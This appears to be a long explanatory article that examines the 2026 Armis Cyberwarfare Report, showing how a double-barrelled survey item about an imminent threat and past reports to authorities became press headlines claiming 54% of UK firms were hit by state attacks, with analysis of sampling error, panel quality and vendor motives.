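# The 2026 Armis Cyberwarfare Report and the claim that 54% of UK firms were hit by state-sponsored attacks

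## The Armis report and its background

The 2026 Armis Cyberwarfare Report, titled *A World Under Pressure*, is a survey of what IT leaders at large organisations think about cyberattacks by foreign governments. Armis, a cybersecurity company based in California, released it on 17 March 2026. TechRadar's *Record number of UK businesses hit by nation state attacks* reported that a record 54% of UK firms suffered state-sponsored attacks in 2025, up from 47% a year earlier. In the Armis report, however, 54% is the share of UK respondents who say both that the threat of cyberwarfare is imminent and that they have already had to report an act of it to the authorities.

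The stronger version spread. Infosecurity Magazine's *Surge in Nation State Attacks on UK Firms Amid Cyber Warfare Fears* also has 54% of UK companies "hit by nation state attacks". The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an automated monitor of harm from AI, and the survey coverage ended up there as an AI incident. The entry, OECD's *AI-Powered Cyberwarfare Attacks Impact Australia and UK* (2026), carries an AI-generated summary about attacks "causing significant harm to organizations in Australia and the UK". Its ground for the label is that 48% of businesses suffered AI-powered attacks, which is the share of UK respondents who told a pollster so. (The OECD warns that these entries do not represent its official views.)

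### What Armis sells and why it runs a survey

Armis sells software that finds the devices on an organisation's network, looks for weaknesses in them and ranks those weaknesses by urgency. The devices include office computers, hospital equipment, factory machinery and sensors. Armis calls this business "cyber exposure management", and its product is Armis Centrix. In *ServiceNow Buys Armis To Improve Its Proactive Security Platform*, the market research firm Forrester traces Armis back to the internet of things (ordinary equipment with a network connection) and still considers it particularly strong there and in industrial systems.

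ServiceNow (2026), the software company that now owns Armis, says that Armis's customers include government agencies and nine of the ten biggest companies on the Fortune list, and that Armis tracks nearly 7 billion devices. Each year Armis surveys people who have a say over IT in organisations of 1,000 or more employees, so the respondents are also potential buyers of its product, Centrix.

Armis has published its cyberwarfare report every year since 2023 and credits it to its research division, Armis Labs. In the previous edition, *Warfare Without Borders* (2025), Armis called the division a "thought leader" that "shapes the discourse around emerging cyber threats". Such reports serve that purpose. A survey with striking percentages gets covered in the trade press, and readers who follow the story back to the report find a product recommendation. In the final chapter of the 2026 edition,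 Armis starts from the premise that cyberwarfare is constant, says that "cyber exposure management becomes essential", and names Armis Centrix as the way to get it. A full-page advertisement for Centrix follows. The 2025 edition ends the same way. The company's blog post on the day of release, *Nation-State Attacks Hit Machine Speed* (2026), also opens with a surge of AI-driven attacks and ends with the case for "AI-native exposure management".

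Armis's commercial interest also shows in the questionnaire. One question asked respondents about gaps in their security operations, and the possible answers included three problems for which Armis sells a remedy: a lack of full visibility of assets (chosen by 21%), a lack of continuous vulnerability assessment (17%) and unmanaged or rogue devices (16%).

Armis's commercial interest does not make any of its figures false, but it does affect how the company interprets them. Worldwide, 79% of respondents said that their organisation was ready to handle a cyberwarfare attack, which would seem to weaken the case for buying Armis's products. In its press release, Armis (2026) called this "a false sense of confidence". There is some support for that interpretation, since half of the respondents also said that their organisation had still not secured its systems adequately after an earlier attack.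 But it allows Armis to treat both worry and confidence as reasons to buy security products.

In a box on readiness, Armis also warns that the security leaders it surveyed may overstate how well things are going "to avoid the appearance of professional negligence", and advises companies to replace "static annual surveys" with simulated attacks. The advice is sensible, and it applies equally to the survey answers that Armis takes at face value.

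### The sale to ServiceNow

Armis was still "a privately held company" when the 2026 report came out, as the report's last page says, but ServiceNow had already agreed to buy it. Sidley (2025), the law firm that represented Armis, announced the sale on 23 December 2025, for US$7.75 billion in cash. A funding round a month earlier had valued Armis at US$6.1 billion. Forrester expected the deal to close in late 2026, but ServiceNow completed the purchase on 20 April 2026, about five weeks after the report's release. Armis has its roots in Israel's technology industry, and Lazarus (2026) noted in *Inside the $8 billion cybersecurity acquisition that rescued ServiceNow from the ‘Saaspocalypse’* that this was the industry's second-largest sale of a startup ever.

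The business now goes by "Armis from ServiceNow", the name Cyware (2026), a security company, used when it announced a partnership in July. Centrix remains available as a separate product. In August, ServiceNow launched six autonomous security products built on Armis and Veza (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Veza, another recent acquisition, tracks who has access to what.

ServiceNow and Armis had agreed the sale price in December, so a report in March could hardly have raised it. Armis still had the ordinary motive of selling its product, which now belongs to ServiceNow, a much larger company. ServiceNow expects Armis and Veza together to more than triple the market for its security and risk software.

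### The 2026 survey

Censuswide, a polling company hired by Armis, surveyed 1,905 IT decision-makers in the UK, the US, Australia, France, Germany and Italy between 24 November and 8 December 2025. The UK sample was 500, according to Williams (2026), in *UK firms face rising cyberwarfare threat & soaring ransoms*, so British respondents make up a little over a quarter of the total. The report's averages for "Europe" include the UK, so they are not an independent benchmark for the British results.

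According to the methodology page, respondents came from "companies with 1,000+ employees", although the results include separate figures for local authorities, public agencies and the US federal government. The survey excluded small and medium-sized firms, so headlines about "UK businesses" are based on answers from people at large organisations, some of them public bodies. Censuswide belongs to the British Polling Council and follows the Market Research Society's code of conduct, which gives some assurance about how it works. The page gives no information on how Censuswide recruited the respondents, how many people declined, or whether it weighted the answers.

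Most of the UK results concern opinions. Williams lists the main ones:

- 92% are concerned about the impact of cyberwarfare on their organisation.
- 81% are confident that their organisation can detect and respond to a coordinated attack.
- 80% think that geopolitical tensions have increased the threat, up from 74% in the 2025 edition.
- 75% are reconsidering suppliers and spending more on security because of those tensions.

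Fewer survey items deal with actual events. Some 39% said their organisation had suffered an attack and had still not secured itself adequately, and 46% said worries about cyberwarfare had delayed, stalled or stopped digital projects. The figure 54% appears in the report as the UK share at issue here, as the worldwide share of respondents who reported an AI-generated or AI-led attack, and as the worldwide share who said they lack the budget for AI-powered defences.

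Besides the survey, Armis draws on "proprietary data from Armis Labs", according to its press release. In the 2025 edition, Armis listed the sources of such data as the research division itself, an early-warning product and a device database called the Asset Intelligence Engine. The 2026 methodology page covers only the poll, although the report contains many boxes with Armis Labs figures. In one, Armis claims that a quarter of mid-level managers fall for an AI-generated video of their boss. In the foreword, the company's technology chief cites telemetry, meaning data collected from customers' systems, as a sign that the time an attacker needs to break in has dropped "from hours to seconds". Armis does not give the number of cases, the period or the method for either claim, so outsiders cannot check them. Other numbers in the boxes come from elsewhere (a link on the share of employees using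 unapproved AI tools leads to coverage of a Microsoft finding), and several are forecasts. The 54% figure for the UK comes from the survey, so readers can at least compare it with a sample size and dates.

### State attacks, criminal attacks and the NCSC

A state-sponsored or "nation-state" attack is a cyberattack that a government carries out, directs or pays for. Criminals attack for money, and their best-known tool is ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, which summarises the official view at the end of 2024, describes ransomware as the most pervasive cyber threat to UK organisations. In April 2026, the NCSC's head still called criminal activity such as ransomware the most prevalent threat, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Says Iran, China Drive Regular Significant Cyberattacks* (2026).

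State-sponsored and criminal attacks overlap in practice. Hostile states also work through groups they don't directly control, as The Independent noted in its coverage of the official review for 2025. Infosecurity Magazine points out that Russia shelters criminals who attack targets abroad, which helps the Russian state but doesn't make each attack a state operation. North Korea steals to get around sanctions, so an attack by its government can look like ordinary theft. In Armis' survey, 64% of respondents worldwide agreed that new technologies are making it harder to tell espionage, cybercrime and acts of war apart.

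The survey's use of the word "cyberwarfare" does little to distinguish state-sponsored attacks from criminal ones. Armis' published reports contain no definition of the term for respondents, and the 2026 edition's chapter titled "The cost of cyberwarfare worsens" is mostly about ransom payments to criminals.

Attackers also differ in what they want to do once inside. Espionage means copying information quietly while leaving the victim's systems running, whereas disruption means stopping them. In October 2025, a commentator from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, said the state threat is "ever present, particularly when it comes to espionage", but that the year's most disruptive attacks in Britain, on the retailers M&S and Co-op and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, were cybercrime (RUSI, *Times Radio with John Pienaar*, 2025). Some intrusions fall in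 between. A state may break into a power or water network and wait there so that it can cause damage later, which Armis calls pre-positioning. In February 2024, the UK joined a warning about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that had got into critical national infrastructure (services a country depends on, such as energy, water, health and telecoms) in the United States.

IT decision-makers who answer a survey can report only the attacks they noticed, and espionage is the kind they are least likely to notice. When a criminal gang locks a company's files, the company finds out the same day because the gang wants to be paid, but it may not find out for months, if at all, that a foreign intelligence service is in its email.

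The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, deals with both state and criminal cyberattacks in the UK, as Martin (2026) explains in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. It publishes security guidance, takes reports of incidents, helps to manage the serious ones and lists security suppliers that meet its standards. It also publishes an annual review of the threat. The latest, which includes NCSC's *Understanding the threat* (2026), covers September 2025 to August 2026, a period that includes Armis' fieldwork. In April 2026, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne told a conference in Glasgow that most of the "nationally significant" incidents it was handling now came directly or indirectly from states, The Record reported. His statement covers only the most serious incidents, so crime could still be far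 more common overall.

### Which states the respondents fear

British officials and researchers usually name China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as state cyber threats. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) reports that the NCSC's review of that year identified the same four as the persistent threats. In 2025 the NCSC called China "highly sophisticated" and Russia "capable and irresponsible". In 2024 it described Iranian attackers as aggressive and North Korea as intent on raising revenue and gathering intelligence.

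Armis asked respondents which countries' attackers "pose the most cybersecurity risk (to society, your home country, your industry, etc.)". They could evidently name more than one country, since the shares add up to well over 100%. Russia came first among UK respondents in 2026. China had come first a year earlier, according to SecurityBrief UK's *UK firms face rising cyberwarfare threats & GBP £14.2m costs* (2025).

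| Share of UK respondents naming each state | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 71% | 62% |
| China | 74% | 53% |
| North Korea | 37% | 35% |

China's lead in 2025 was only three points, though 52% of UK respondents in that edition agreed that China was a bigger threat than Russia. Russia has since moved into first place, even though its share fell by nine points, because China's fell by 21. It is hard to believe that British IT managers became so much less worried about China while general concern about cyberwarfare rose. Armis does not explain the drop. Perhaps respondents named fewer countries the second time, or the format of the question changed.

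The question is about respondents' fears for society and their home country as much as for their own employer, so the ranking cannot show who attacked these organisations. The ranking also dates quickly. Only 19% of respondents worldwide named Iran, but the fieldwork ended three months before Handala, an Iranian group, claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems and devices at the American medical technology company Stryker. In April 2026, Horne named China, Russia and Iran as the main hostile states, whereas Armis' UK respondents had put North Korea third.

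## What the 54% figure counts

On the UK page of the 2026 edition, Armis says in one sentence that British respondents (54%) were the second most likely of any country to call the cyberwarfare threat imminent, "sharing they have already had to report an act of cyberwarfare to authorities". Australians were the most likely, at 72%, and the combined figure for the four European countries was 43%. In its press release, Armis gives the worldwide figure as half of all respondents and uses "and" to join the two claims, that the threat is imminent and that they have had to report an act of cyberwarfare. Armis also joins them with "and" in *Federal IT Under Attack* (2026), a companion report on 100 IT decision-makers in the US federal government, where the share was 57%.

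These are all paraphrases. Armis released neither the questionnaire nor Censuswide's tables with the report, so outsiders can't check the exact wording. In all of the paraphrases, a single answer covers both the imminence of the threat and a report to the authorities. None of them sets a period, so an IT manager in the National Health Service who reported the WannaCry malware outbreak of 2017 could truthfully have said yes in late 2025. None of them mentions a government as the attacker.

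### How the wording changed in the press

Williams, writing for SecurityBrief, kept the second half of the item but left out "imminent", writing that 54% "have reported an act of cyberwarfare to the authorities". That is close to what Armis published, but the article's opening goes further, saying that UK organisations are reporting "more suspected nation-state cyberattacks". Infosecurity Magazine and TechRadar dropped both the imminence and the authorities, added a time limit ("last year") and replaced cyberwarfare with attacks by states. SC Media's *UK firms face surge in state-sponsored cyberattacks amid AI escalation* summarises the TechRadar article, but says companies "experienced" an attack where TechRadar had written that they "reported suffering" one.

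| Account | Threat imminent | Report to the authorities | Period | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armis, UK page | Yes | Yes | None | An act of cyberwarfare |
| Williams | No | Yes | None | An act of cyberwarfare |
| Infosecurity Magazine | No | No | Last year | Nation-state attacks |
| TechRadar | No | No | 2025 | A state-sponsored attack |
| SC Media | No | No | 2025 | A state-sponsored attack |

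The verb "report" may have contributed to the change. In the survey item it means notifying the authorities, but in TechRadar's sentence it means telling a pollster, and a reader who has only that sentence can't tell that the survey item mentioned the authorities. Something similar happened in Australia. Cyber Daily's *Shields up! Australian organisations are bearing the brunt of cyber warfare attacks* (2026) states in its introduction that over 70% of respondents reported acts of cyberwarfare, which is roughly right, but the article itself presents the 72% as a rate of "nation-state activity" over "the last 12 months".

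The stronger wording may have come from Armis rather than the journalists. Armis presumably sent British newsrooms separate material, since the British articles contain UK results that are missing from the report's UK page, and Williams also quotes Armis' regional director for the UK and Ireland. Armis has blurred the distinction before. The 2024 edition, *The Invisible Front Line*, states that over 51% of healthcare organisations "already report experiencing a cyberwarfare incident", though it is unclear whether that figure comes from the same survey item. The result can be reported accurately in one sentence, as Raywood's *UK Businesses Concerned on Geopolitical Events and Related Attacks* did a year before the 54% headlines, when it gave the previous UK figure of 47% with both halves of the item.

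The coverage also changed the meaning of the 92% figure, the share of UK respondents concerned about cyberwarfare. Armis printed the question in the 2025 edition, and it was how concerned respondents were about the impact "on your organization as a whole". Infosecurity Magazine described this as concern about "a full-scale cyber war", and TechRadar as worry about an "all-out" one. The "full-scale" wording probably came from a different item, on whether state attackers' capabilities could set off a "full-scale cyberwar" that cripples critical infrastructure worldwide. The UK share on that item was 76%.

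A manager can be concerned about what an attack would do to the company's order system without expecting a war. "Concerned" also includes milder worry. Armis counted 89% of respondents worldwide as concerned in 2026, but only 48% described themselves as very concerned.

The 2026 edition gives 54% for several findings, so they are easy to confuse without the labels. Besides the UK result and the two worldwide findings on AI-led attacks and AI budgets, 54% is the share using multi-factor authentication and the share of Italians who say complex regulation has overwhelmed their security team. The 92% on the regional pages is the US figure.

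### One answer to two questions

Survey methodologists call an item like this a double-barrelled question and usually advise splitting it. The 54% figure represents 270 of the 500 UK respondents. It would be the same if 250 of them had reported something to the authorities and 20 agreed only because they think the threat is imminent, or if 50 had reported something and 220 were expressing a worry.

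How far the figure can be off depends on how people handled the two halves:

- If everyone said yes only when both halves were true, then at least 54% had made a report. The true share of reporters would be higher, because some people may have made a report and not consider the threat imminent.
- If everyone said yes when either half was true, then at most 54% had made a report, and the true share could be anywhere down to zero.

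A real sample will contain both kinds of reader, so 54% is neither a minimum nor a maximum. The statement is also inconsistent, because "imminent" describes something that has not happened yet, while the second half describes something that already has. A security chief who deals with hostile states every month might reject the statement because the threat arrived long ago.

Earlier editions give some idea of how much the word "imminent" affects the figure. The 2023 edition used only the reporting half of the wording. The UK share was 42% in the country analysis (Armis, 2022), and the worldwide share was 45% in the global report (Armis, 2022). The wording that joins the two halves appears a year later in the headline of a press release, Armis' *42% of IT leaders worldwide fear threat is imminent*. The worldwide share barely changed when the "imminent" half was added. This is only mild evidence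 that most people who said yes had some report in mind, because the second survey covered fewer countries and larger companies.

In the 2025 edition, Armis wrote that only 29% of Italians "agree that the threat is imminent". If that is the joined item with its second half cut off, respondents were probably asked whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement. This format is prone to acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement they are given. When researchers put a statement to one group and its opposite to a similar group, the two shares that agree can add up to more than 100%. People with this tendency can easily agree with a long statement that has a worrying first half and a factual second half.

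The 2024 edition also shows signs of easy agreement. According to Armis, every German respondent considered their organisation prepared for cyberwarfare, yet only 46% said it had a contingency plan for cyberwarfare. Respondents may tend to agree with survey statements, or professional pride may lead them to overstate their readiness. Either way, a yes from these respondents is weak evidence about their organisation.

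The joined sentence could instead have been one option in a multiple-choice list, the format Armis used for its question on response times, where each option is a full sentence. Respondents would then have picked the one closest to their situation, and the result would depend on the other options, which Armis has not published.

### What a respondent might have reported

Even if all 270 people had reported something, what they reported would depend on what they understood by "an act of cyberwarfare". Official forms do not use the phrase, and British law has no general duty to report cyberwarfare as such. Companies must tell the data protection regulator about certain breaches of personal data within 72 hours, and operators of essential services must tell their own regulator about serious disruption. Those duties apply whoever the attacker was. Companies can also report voluntarily to the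 police or to the NCSC, which accepts suspicious emails from anyone.

So a yes could refer to very different events. It could be a phishing email (a message that tries to trick the reader into giving away a password) that someone in IT forwarded because the sender's address looked Russian. It could be a data-breach notice after a criminal gang stole customer records, or a call to the police about ransomware. It could also be an intrusion that investigators traced to a foreign intelligence service. Most readers will picture only the last of these when they see "hit by nation state attacks", but the survey result gives the forwarded email the same weight.

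Armis printed a definition of cyberwarfare at the front of the 2023 edition but didn't say whether respondents had seen it. The definition covers cyberattacks "causing comparable harm to actual warfare and/or disrupting vital systems or services", and lists espionage, sabotage, propaganda and intimidation among the possible aims. It doesn't require a government to be involved, so a ransomware gang that shuts down a hospital meets it. Although espionage is a listed aim, a state that quietly copies a company's designs may fall outside the definition, because copying disrupts nothing. Armis used the term just as broadly in the text, where one of the main examples in the chapter on government agencies is the attack on Costa Rica by Conti, which Armis describes as a Russian ransomware group.

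inCyber News, a cybersecurity publication, called this definition "very broad" and found that the report leaned towards overdramatisation. The same article then gave the worldwide 45% as the share who had "reported a cyberattack". That is a looser paraphrase than the British ones, but quite possibly nearer to what respondents meant.

The 2023 figures support a broad reading. Armis found that among respondents at firms with more than 100 employees, 63% in the United States and 61% in Australia, Japan and Singapore combined had reported an act of cyberwarfare to the authorities. It is hard to believe that foreign governments had attacked nearly two-thirds of such firms in America, and that the firms had noticed, identified the attacker and told the authorities. In the Asia-Pacific group, only 53% said in the same survey that their company had suffered a cybersecurity breach, so at least 8%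 of respondents there must have reported an act of cyberwarfare without having had a breach. They may have reported failed attempts or suspicious emails, or they may have answered carelessly.

The respondents also may not have known the answer. In the 2023 edition, for which Armis lists job titles, the largest group was IT project managers (1,831 of 6,021 respondents). Only 241 were chief information security officers, the executives most likely to handle a report to the authorities. The published description of the 2026 respondents is just "IT decision-makers". The question may also have covered the respondent's own experience, which could include a previous job.

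The last change in the press, from "cyberwarfare" to "state-sponsored attack", therefore adds a fact that the survey did not collect. To say that a state was behind an attack, someone has to identify the attacker. In the 2026 edition, Armis calls this "the difficult attribution game" and warns security teams against spending too much effort on it. Nothing in the published material indicates that Censuswide asked whether anyone had confirmed the attacker's identity.

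### How the figure fits the other answers

If about half of large British organisations had been attacked by foreign states and had reported it, those attacks should be prominent in the rest of the survey. In the 2025 edition they are not. Armis asked respondents to choose up to three answers for the biggest cybersecurity threat facing their organisation. The worldwide results were:

| Threat | Share choosing it |
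|---|---|
| Data breaches | 44% |
| Phishing | 41% |
| Malware | 37% |
| AI-powered cyberattacks | 37% |
| Ransomware | 33% |
| Human error | 24% |
| Supply chain attacks | 17% |
| Espionage or sabotage | 17% |
| Nation-state-sponsored attacks | 10% |

State-sponsored attacks ranked last of the nine options, just below espionage and sabotage. At most 27% of respondents picked either one, which would be the total if nobody picked both. In the same edition, 47% of UK respondents said that the threat of cyberwarfare was imminent and that they had reported an act of cyberwarfare.

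The comparison is imperfect. The 10% figure is worldwide, with no published UK equivalent, and concerns the biggest threats, whereas the 47% includes past events. The options also mix attackers with methods, so a respondent whose company had received phishing emails from Russian intelligence might well have ticked "phishing". Still, among people who had been through a foreign government attack serious enough to report to the authorities, surely more than 10% would put such attacks among their top three worries.

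Earlier editions show the same mismatch. In 2023, preventing a nation-state attack was the lowest-ranked security priority worldwide, but 45% of respondents said they had reported an act of cyberwarfare. In 2024, when respondents could name up to five priorities, 23% chose preventing cyberwarfare attacks, while 42% gave the combined answer about an imminent threat and a report. The simplest explanation is that many respondents use "cyberwarfare" for incidents that they list as phishing, malware or data breaches when the survey offers those terms.

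The breach figures in the 2026 edition support the same conclusion. Armis found that 66% of UK respondents had experienced one or two breaches and gave no UK figure for more than two, so the share with at least one breach is between 66% and 100%. If every reported act of cyberwarfare had been a breach by a foreign state, states would have breached between 54% and 82% of the organisations that had ever had a breach. That would be very hard to reconcile with the NCSC's view that crime is the most prevalent threat. Either many of the reported acts were not breaches, or many were not carried out by states.

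### Attacks that nobody noticed

The headline figures could plausibly be too low, because espionage often goes unnoticed. In the 2024 edition, only 49% of organisations said they could see all the devices and software connected to their networks, and Armis inferred from this that the real number of breaches was "probably much worse" than respondents thought. In 2026, 16% of respondents worldwide said their organisation typically detects and responds to a significant attack only after it has occurred. Some victims who do notice an attack will not report it; 19% of those surveyed for the 2024 edition were unsure whom to contact after one.

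This is a good reason to think that more organisations have had a state attacker in their systems than know about it. If every phishing email and automated probe by a state-backed group also counts as an attack, the share of large British organisations affected might be well above 54%.

The 54% leaves out companies that never detected an intrusion, because they had nothing to report. These missing cases lower the figure, while forwarded emails, criminal attacks and answers about an imminent threat raise it. Armis has published nothing that shows the size of either error, so undetected intrusions do not justify treating the figure as a count of victims.

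## Whether the UK share is a record

TechRadar called the number of UK businesses hit in 2025 a record, but Armis does not use that word for the UK figure in its 2026 report. The company has run the survey only four times, so "record" means the highest of four results.

| Edition | Fieldwork | UK respondents | Company size (employees) | UK share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | September to October 2022 | 1,003 | More than 100 | 42% |
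| 2024 | October 2023 and February 2024 | Unknown | More than 1,000 (first survey) | 49% |
| 2025 | December 2024 | 501 | 1,000 or more | 47% |
| 2026 | November to December 2025 | 500 | 1,000 or more | 54% |

The 49% figure comes from the trade press. Knowles (2024), in *UK IT leaders skeptical of government's ability to thwart cyberwarfare*, wrote that almost half of UK firms had reported cyberwarfare incidents to the authorities, but gave only the worldwide sample size, which was more than 2,600. The UK sample size for the 2025 edition comes from *Half of UK Firms Delay Digital Projects*, published by Daily Security Review, a minor site.

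Even if the true share had never changed, the latest of the four surveys would have had roughly a one in four chance of showing the highest figure. The question also has no time limit, so anyone who has ever made a report can say yes in every later edition. The share could therefore rise gradually each year while the number of new attacks stayed flat or fell, which makes a new high close to what one should expect.

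### What changed between editions

The 2023 edition covered firms with more than 100 employees, while later editions covered organisations with 1,000 or more. Bigger organisations seem to report more incidents. In the 2024 edition, Armis found that 32% of organisations with 1,750 to 1,999 employees had suffered more than two breaches, compared with 19% of those with 1,000 to 1,249. Dropping the smaller firms could therefore have raised the UK share even if attacks had not increased. Armis also added the word "imminent" at the same time, so the rise from 42% to 49% is very weak evidence of a trend.

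The size of the UK sample in the 2024 edition is also unclear, because Armis pooled two surveys. Censuswide questioned 1,603 IT decision-makers in October 2023 and another 1,003 "IT and cybersecurity professionals" in February 2024. Each survey covered five countries, with Canada replacing Singapore in the second. Armis does not say whether the cyberwarfare question was in one survey or both. If Censuswide split each survey evenly among its countries, the 49% could be based on about 320 British respondents (first survey only), 200 (second only) or 520 (both).

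The last two editions are much more alike. They cover the same six countries and the same size of company, about a year apart, with almost the same number of British respondents. This makes the rise from 47% to 54% the fairest comparison in the series.

Other UK answers moved in ways that are hard to square with a steady rise in attacks:

| UK respondents | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
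| Reported an act of cyberwarfare (from 2024, joined with "imminent") | 42% | 49% | 47% | 54% |
| Concerned about the impact of cyberwarfare | 62% | 56% | 88% | 92% |
| Digital projects stalled or stopped because of it | 57% | 64% | 49% | 46% |

Concern rose by 32 points in the ten months before December 2024. Armis reported that the worldwide share who thought geopolitical tensions had increased the threat rose from 41% to 77% over the same period. British confidence in the government's ability to defend the country had fallen from 77% to 48% a year earlier, according to ITPro's *UK IT leaders say government can't be trusted to defend businesses*. In Germany, the share who considered their organisation prepared fell from 100% in the 2024 edition to 68% in the 2026 edition. Opinions do change, but swings this large suggest that Armis changed the questions or answer options, or that Censuswide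 reached a different sort of respondent.

Answers to the cyberwarfare question varied less between editions than the opinions did, but they don't follow the other answers about events either. In the 2024 edition, only 18% of British respondents had seen more threat activity on their network in the previous six months. A year later 40% had, yet the share who gave the cyberwarfare answer fell by two points. If states were attacking more British firms, one would also expect more stalled digital projects. But the latest figure, 46%, is the lowest of the four editions, and so a record by TechRadar's standard, even though the question now also counts projects that were only delayed.

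### How much of the rise could be chance

If Censuswide had picked its 500 British respondents at random from everyone eligible, the standard error, which measures how much the share would typically vary from one such sample to another, would be the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n is the number of respondents. For the 2026 edition, that is the square root of 0.54 × 0.46 / 500, or about 2.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of ±4.4 points, so the plausible range would be from just under 50% to just over 58%.

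The 2025 figure also has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the standard error of the difference between the two surveys is about 3.2 points (the square root of the sum of the squared errors). The 95% interval for the rise from 47% to 54% is then 7 ± 6.2, or roughly 1 to 13 points. On this calculation the rise is probably real, but it could be very small. If about five of the 270 people who said yes had said no, the interval would have included zero.

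The case for a record is weaker than the case for a rise, because the previous high was 49%. Even if that figure came from 1,000 British respondents, the confidence interval for the five-point difference would run from slightly below zero to about 10 points. To exclude zero, Armis would have needed more than 1,600 of its 2,606 respondents across six countries to be British. The survey therefore doesn't establish that the share was higher in late 2025 than in the 2024 edition. The 12-point gap between 54% and the original 42% is far too big to be sampling error, but the changes in company size and wording make those two figures hard to compare.

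The worldwide results offer some support for a real change in how people answered. The worldwide share was 45% in the 2023 edition, 42% in the next (Armis, 2024), 43% in the 2025 edition, according to GovTech Review's *Australia under attack as higher cyber threat activity observed* (2025), and 50% in 2026. The latest rise is seven points, the same as the British one, but the larger samples of 1,800 and 1,905 respondents narrow the interval to about 4 to 10 points. Since the whole sample moved by the same amount, the British rise seems unlikely to be pure chance, but it may not be specific to Britain.

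Armis reports year-on-year changes throughout the 2026 edition without margins of error. In the UK government's survey of businesses and charities, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), the share of businesses with a negative outcome from a breach went from 13% to 16%. The survey report nevertheless describes this as consistent with the year before because the difference was not statistically significant.

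### Where the respondents probably came from

All of these margins assume random samples, which Censuswide almost certainly didn't draw. The survey's speed and sample sizes suggest that it used an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Censuswide completed the February 2024 survey, of 1,003 specialists in five countries, in four days. In the 2023 edition, six countries had 500 or 501 respondents each. The final size of a random sample depends on how many people agree to take part, so numbers this neat usually mean that the pollster set a quota for each country and closed the survey when it was full.

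People typically join a panel of this kind through a website or an app and earn points or a small payment for each completed survey. When a client wants IT decision-makers at large companies, the pollster usually starts by asking about job, employer and responsibilities, and lets through only those with the right answers. Anyone screened out usually earns little or nothing. Regular panel members can therefore learn that they earn more by claiming a senior job, and the opening questions often make it fairly obvious which job the client wants.

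False claims about a job matter most when the job is rare. If a panel of 20,000 people included 100 real IT decision-makers at large companies, and just 1% of the other 19,900 falsely claimed to be one, then 199 of the 299 people who passed the screening, or two-thirds, would be impostors. Pollsters have defences against this, such as trick questions, checks on people who answer too quickly and panels that verify employment. Censuswide may well use them, but the methodology page in the 2026 edition doesn't mention any.

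Impostors who click at random would change the 54% little, since on a yes-or-no item they pull the result towards 50%. People who agree with everything are a bigger problem. If they made up a tenth of the British sample, the share among everyone else would be 49%. They are a less convincing explanation for the whole seven-point rise since the 2025 edition. If they made up 5% of the 2025 sample, their proportion would have had to more than triple, to about 18%, to produce 54% with no change among the genuine respondents. A smaller shift in the make-up of the panel could still account for a few of the seven points, and the lower end of the interval for the rise is only one point above zero.

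The 54% is a share of respondents. The published method does not rule out several respondents working for the same employer, so the share of firms could be different.

Government statisticians have made similar criticisms of the industry's surveys in general. *Cyber security breaches survey 2024 technical report* (2024) lists reasons why other cyber surveys may give different results: a focus on larger organisations, small UK samples in multi-country studies, and samples that are only partly representative or collected only online. The first two apply to Armis' survey, and the third very probably does. The official survey aims to represent UK businesses of all sizes.

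### Why Australia comes first

In the 2026 edition, the share was 72% in Australia, 54% in the UK and 43% in Europe. The European figure includes the UK, which raises it. Armis doesn't give sample sizes for France, Germany and Italy, but on any likely split their combined share would be about 35%. The 2023 edition had a similar spread. The share was above 60% in the United States and the Asia-Pacific countries, and 33% in a group that Armis calls EMEA (Europe, the Middle East and Africa), though all ten of its countries are European. Without the UK, the EMEA share drops to about 29%.

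The obvious reading is that hostile states attack some countries more than others. This is how the Australian result reached the public, in KBI.Media's *Armis Research Reveals Australia Experiencing the Highest Volume of Cyberwarfare Attacks*, where the full headline continues "of Any Country Globally". Armis had surveyed six countries, and 200 people in Australia. Sampling error on 200 people is about ±6 points, so chance doesn't explain an 18-point lead over the UK. But the attack explanation has trouble with the other answers. In the 2023 edition, Armis also asked about breaches:

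| Region (2023 edition) | At least one breach | Reported an act of cyberwarfare |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 73% | 63% |
| Europe ("EMEA") | 58% | 33% |
| Australia, Japan and Singapore | 53% | 61% |

European respondents were slightly more likely than those in the Asia-Pacific group to have had a breach, but only about half as likely to have reported an act of cyberwarfare. Nothing else in the survey suggests that this is because foreign governments concentrated on Asia and the Pacific while criminals hit Europe, though that is possible.

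In 2026, 62% of Australian respondents said that nation-states would never target their organisation, the highest share in any of the six countries, KBI.Media reported. Since 72% said they had reported an act of cyberwarfare, at least 34% must have given both answers. Either these people don't think of cyberwarfare as something that states do, or they agreed with both statements without much thought. Both explanations make the 72% less reliable as a rate of state attacks.

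Reporting rules could explain part of the Australian figure. Armis notes in the 2026 edition that Australia was the first country to require disclosure of ransomware payments within 72 hours. The rule took effect in May 2025, between the last two surveys, and the Australian share rose from 56% to 72%. A company that paid a criminal gang and filed the required notice might well count it as a report to the authorities. Rules don't explain the older gap between America and Europe, though. By 2022, the duty to report breaches of personal data applied across the EU and in the UK, while the United States had no general federal equivalent, so Europe should have had the higher figure if legal duties drove the answers.

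That leaves answering habits, which fit the pattern rather well. Unusually high shares of Australians gave answers that point in opposite directions. They were the most worried about cyberwarfare (95%) and also the most confident that their government could defend them against it (70%). Among them, 84% said that state attackers could set off a cyberwar that cripples critical infrastructure worldwide, while 73%, again the highest share, thought that fear of mutual damage still deters states from major attacks. In the 2023 edition, Americans were both the most concerned and the most satisfied with their security budgets. People can hold such views together, but high agreement with nearly everything would also appear if respondents in some countries were readier to say yes.

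Translation may add to this. Censuswide presumably surveyed French, German and Italian respondents in their own languages. A literal translation of "act of cyberwarfare" may sound closer to real war than the English phrase does, so fewer people would apply it to a phishing email.

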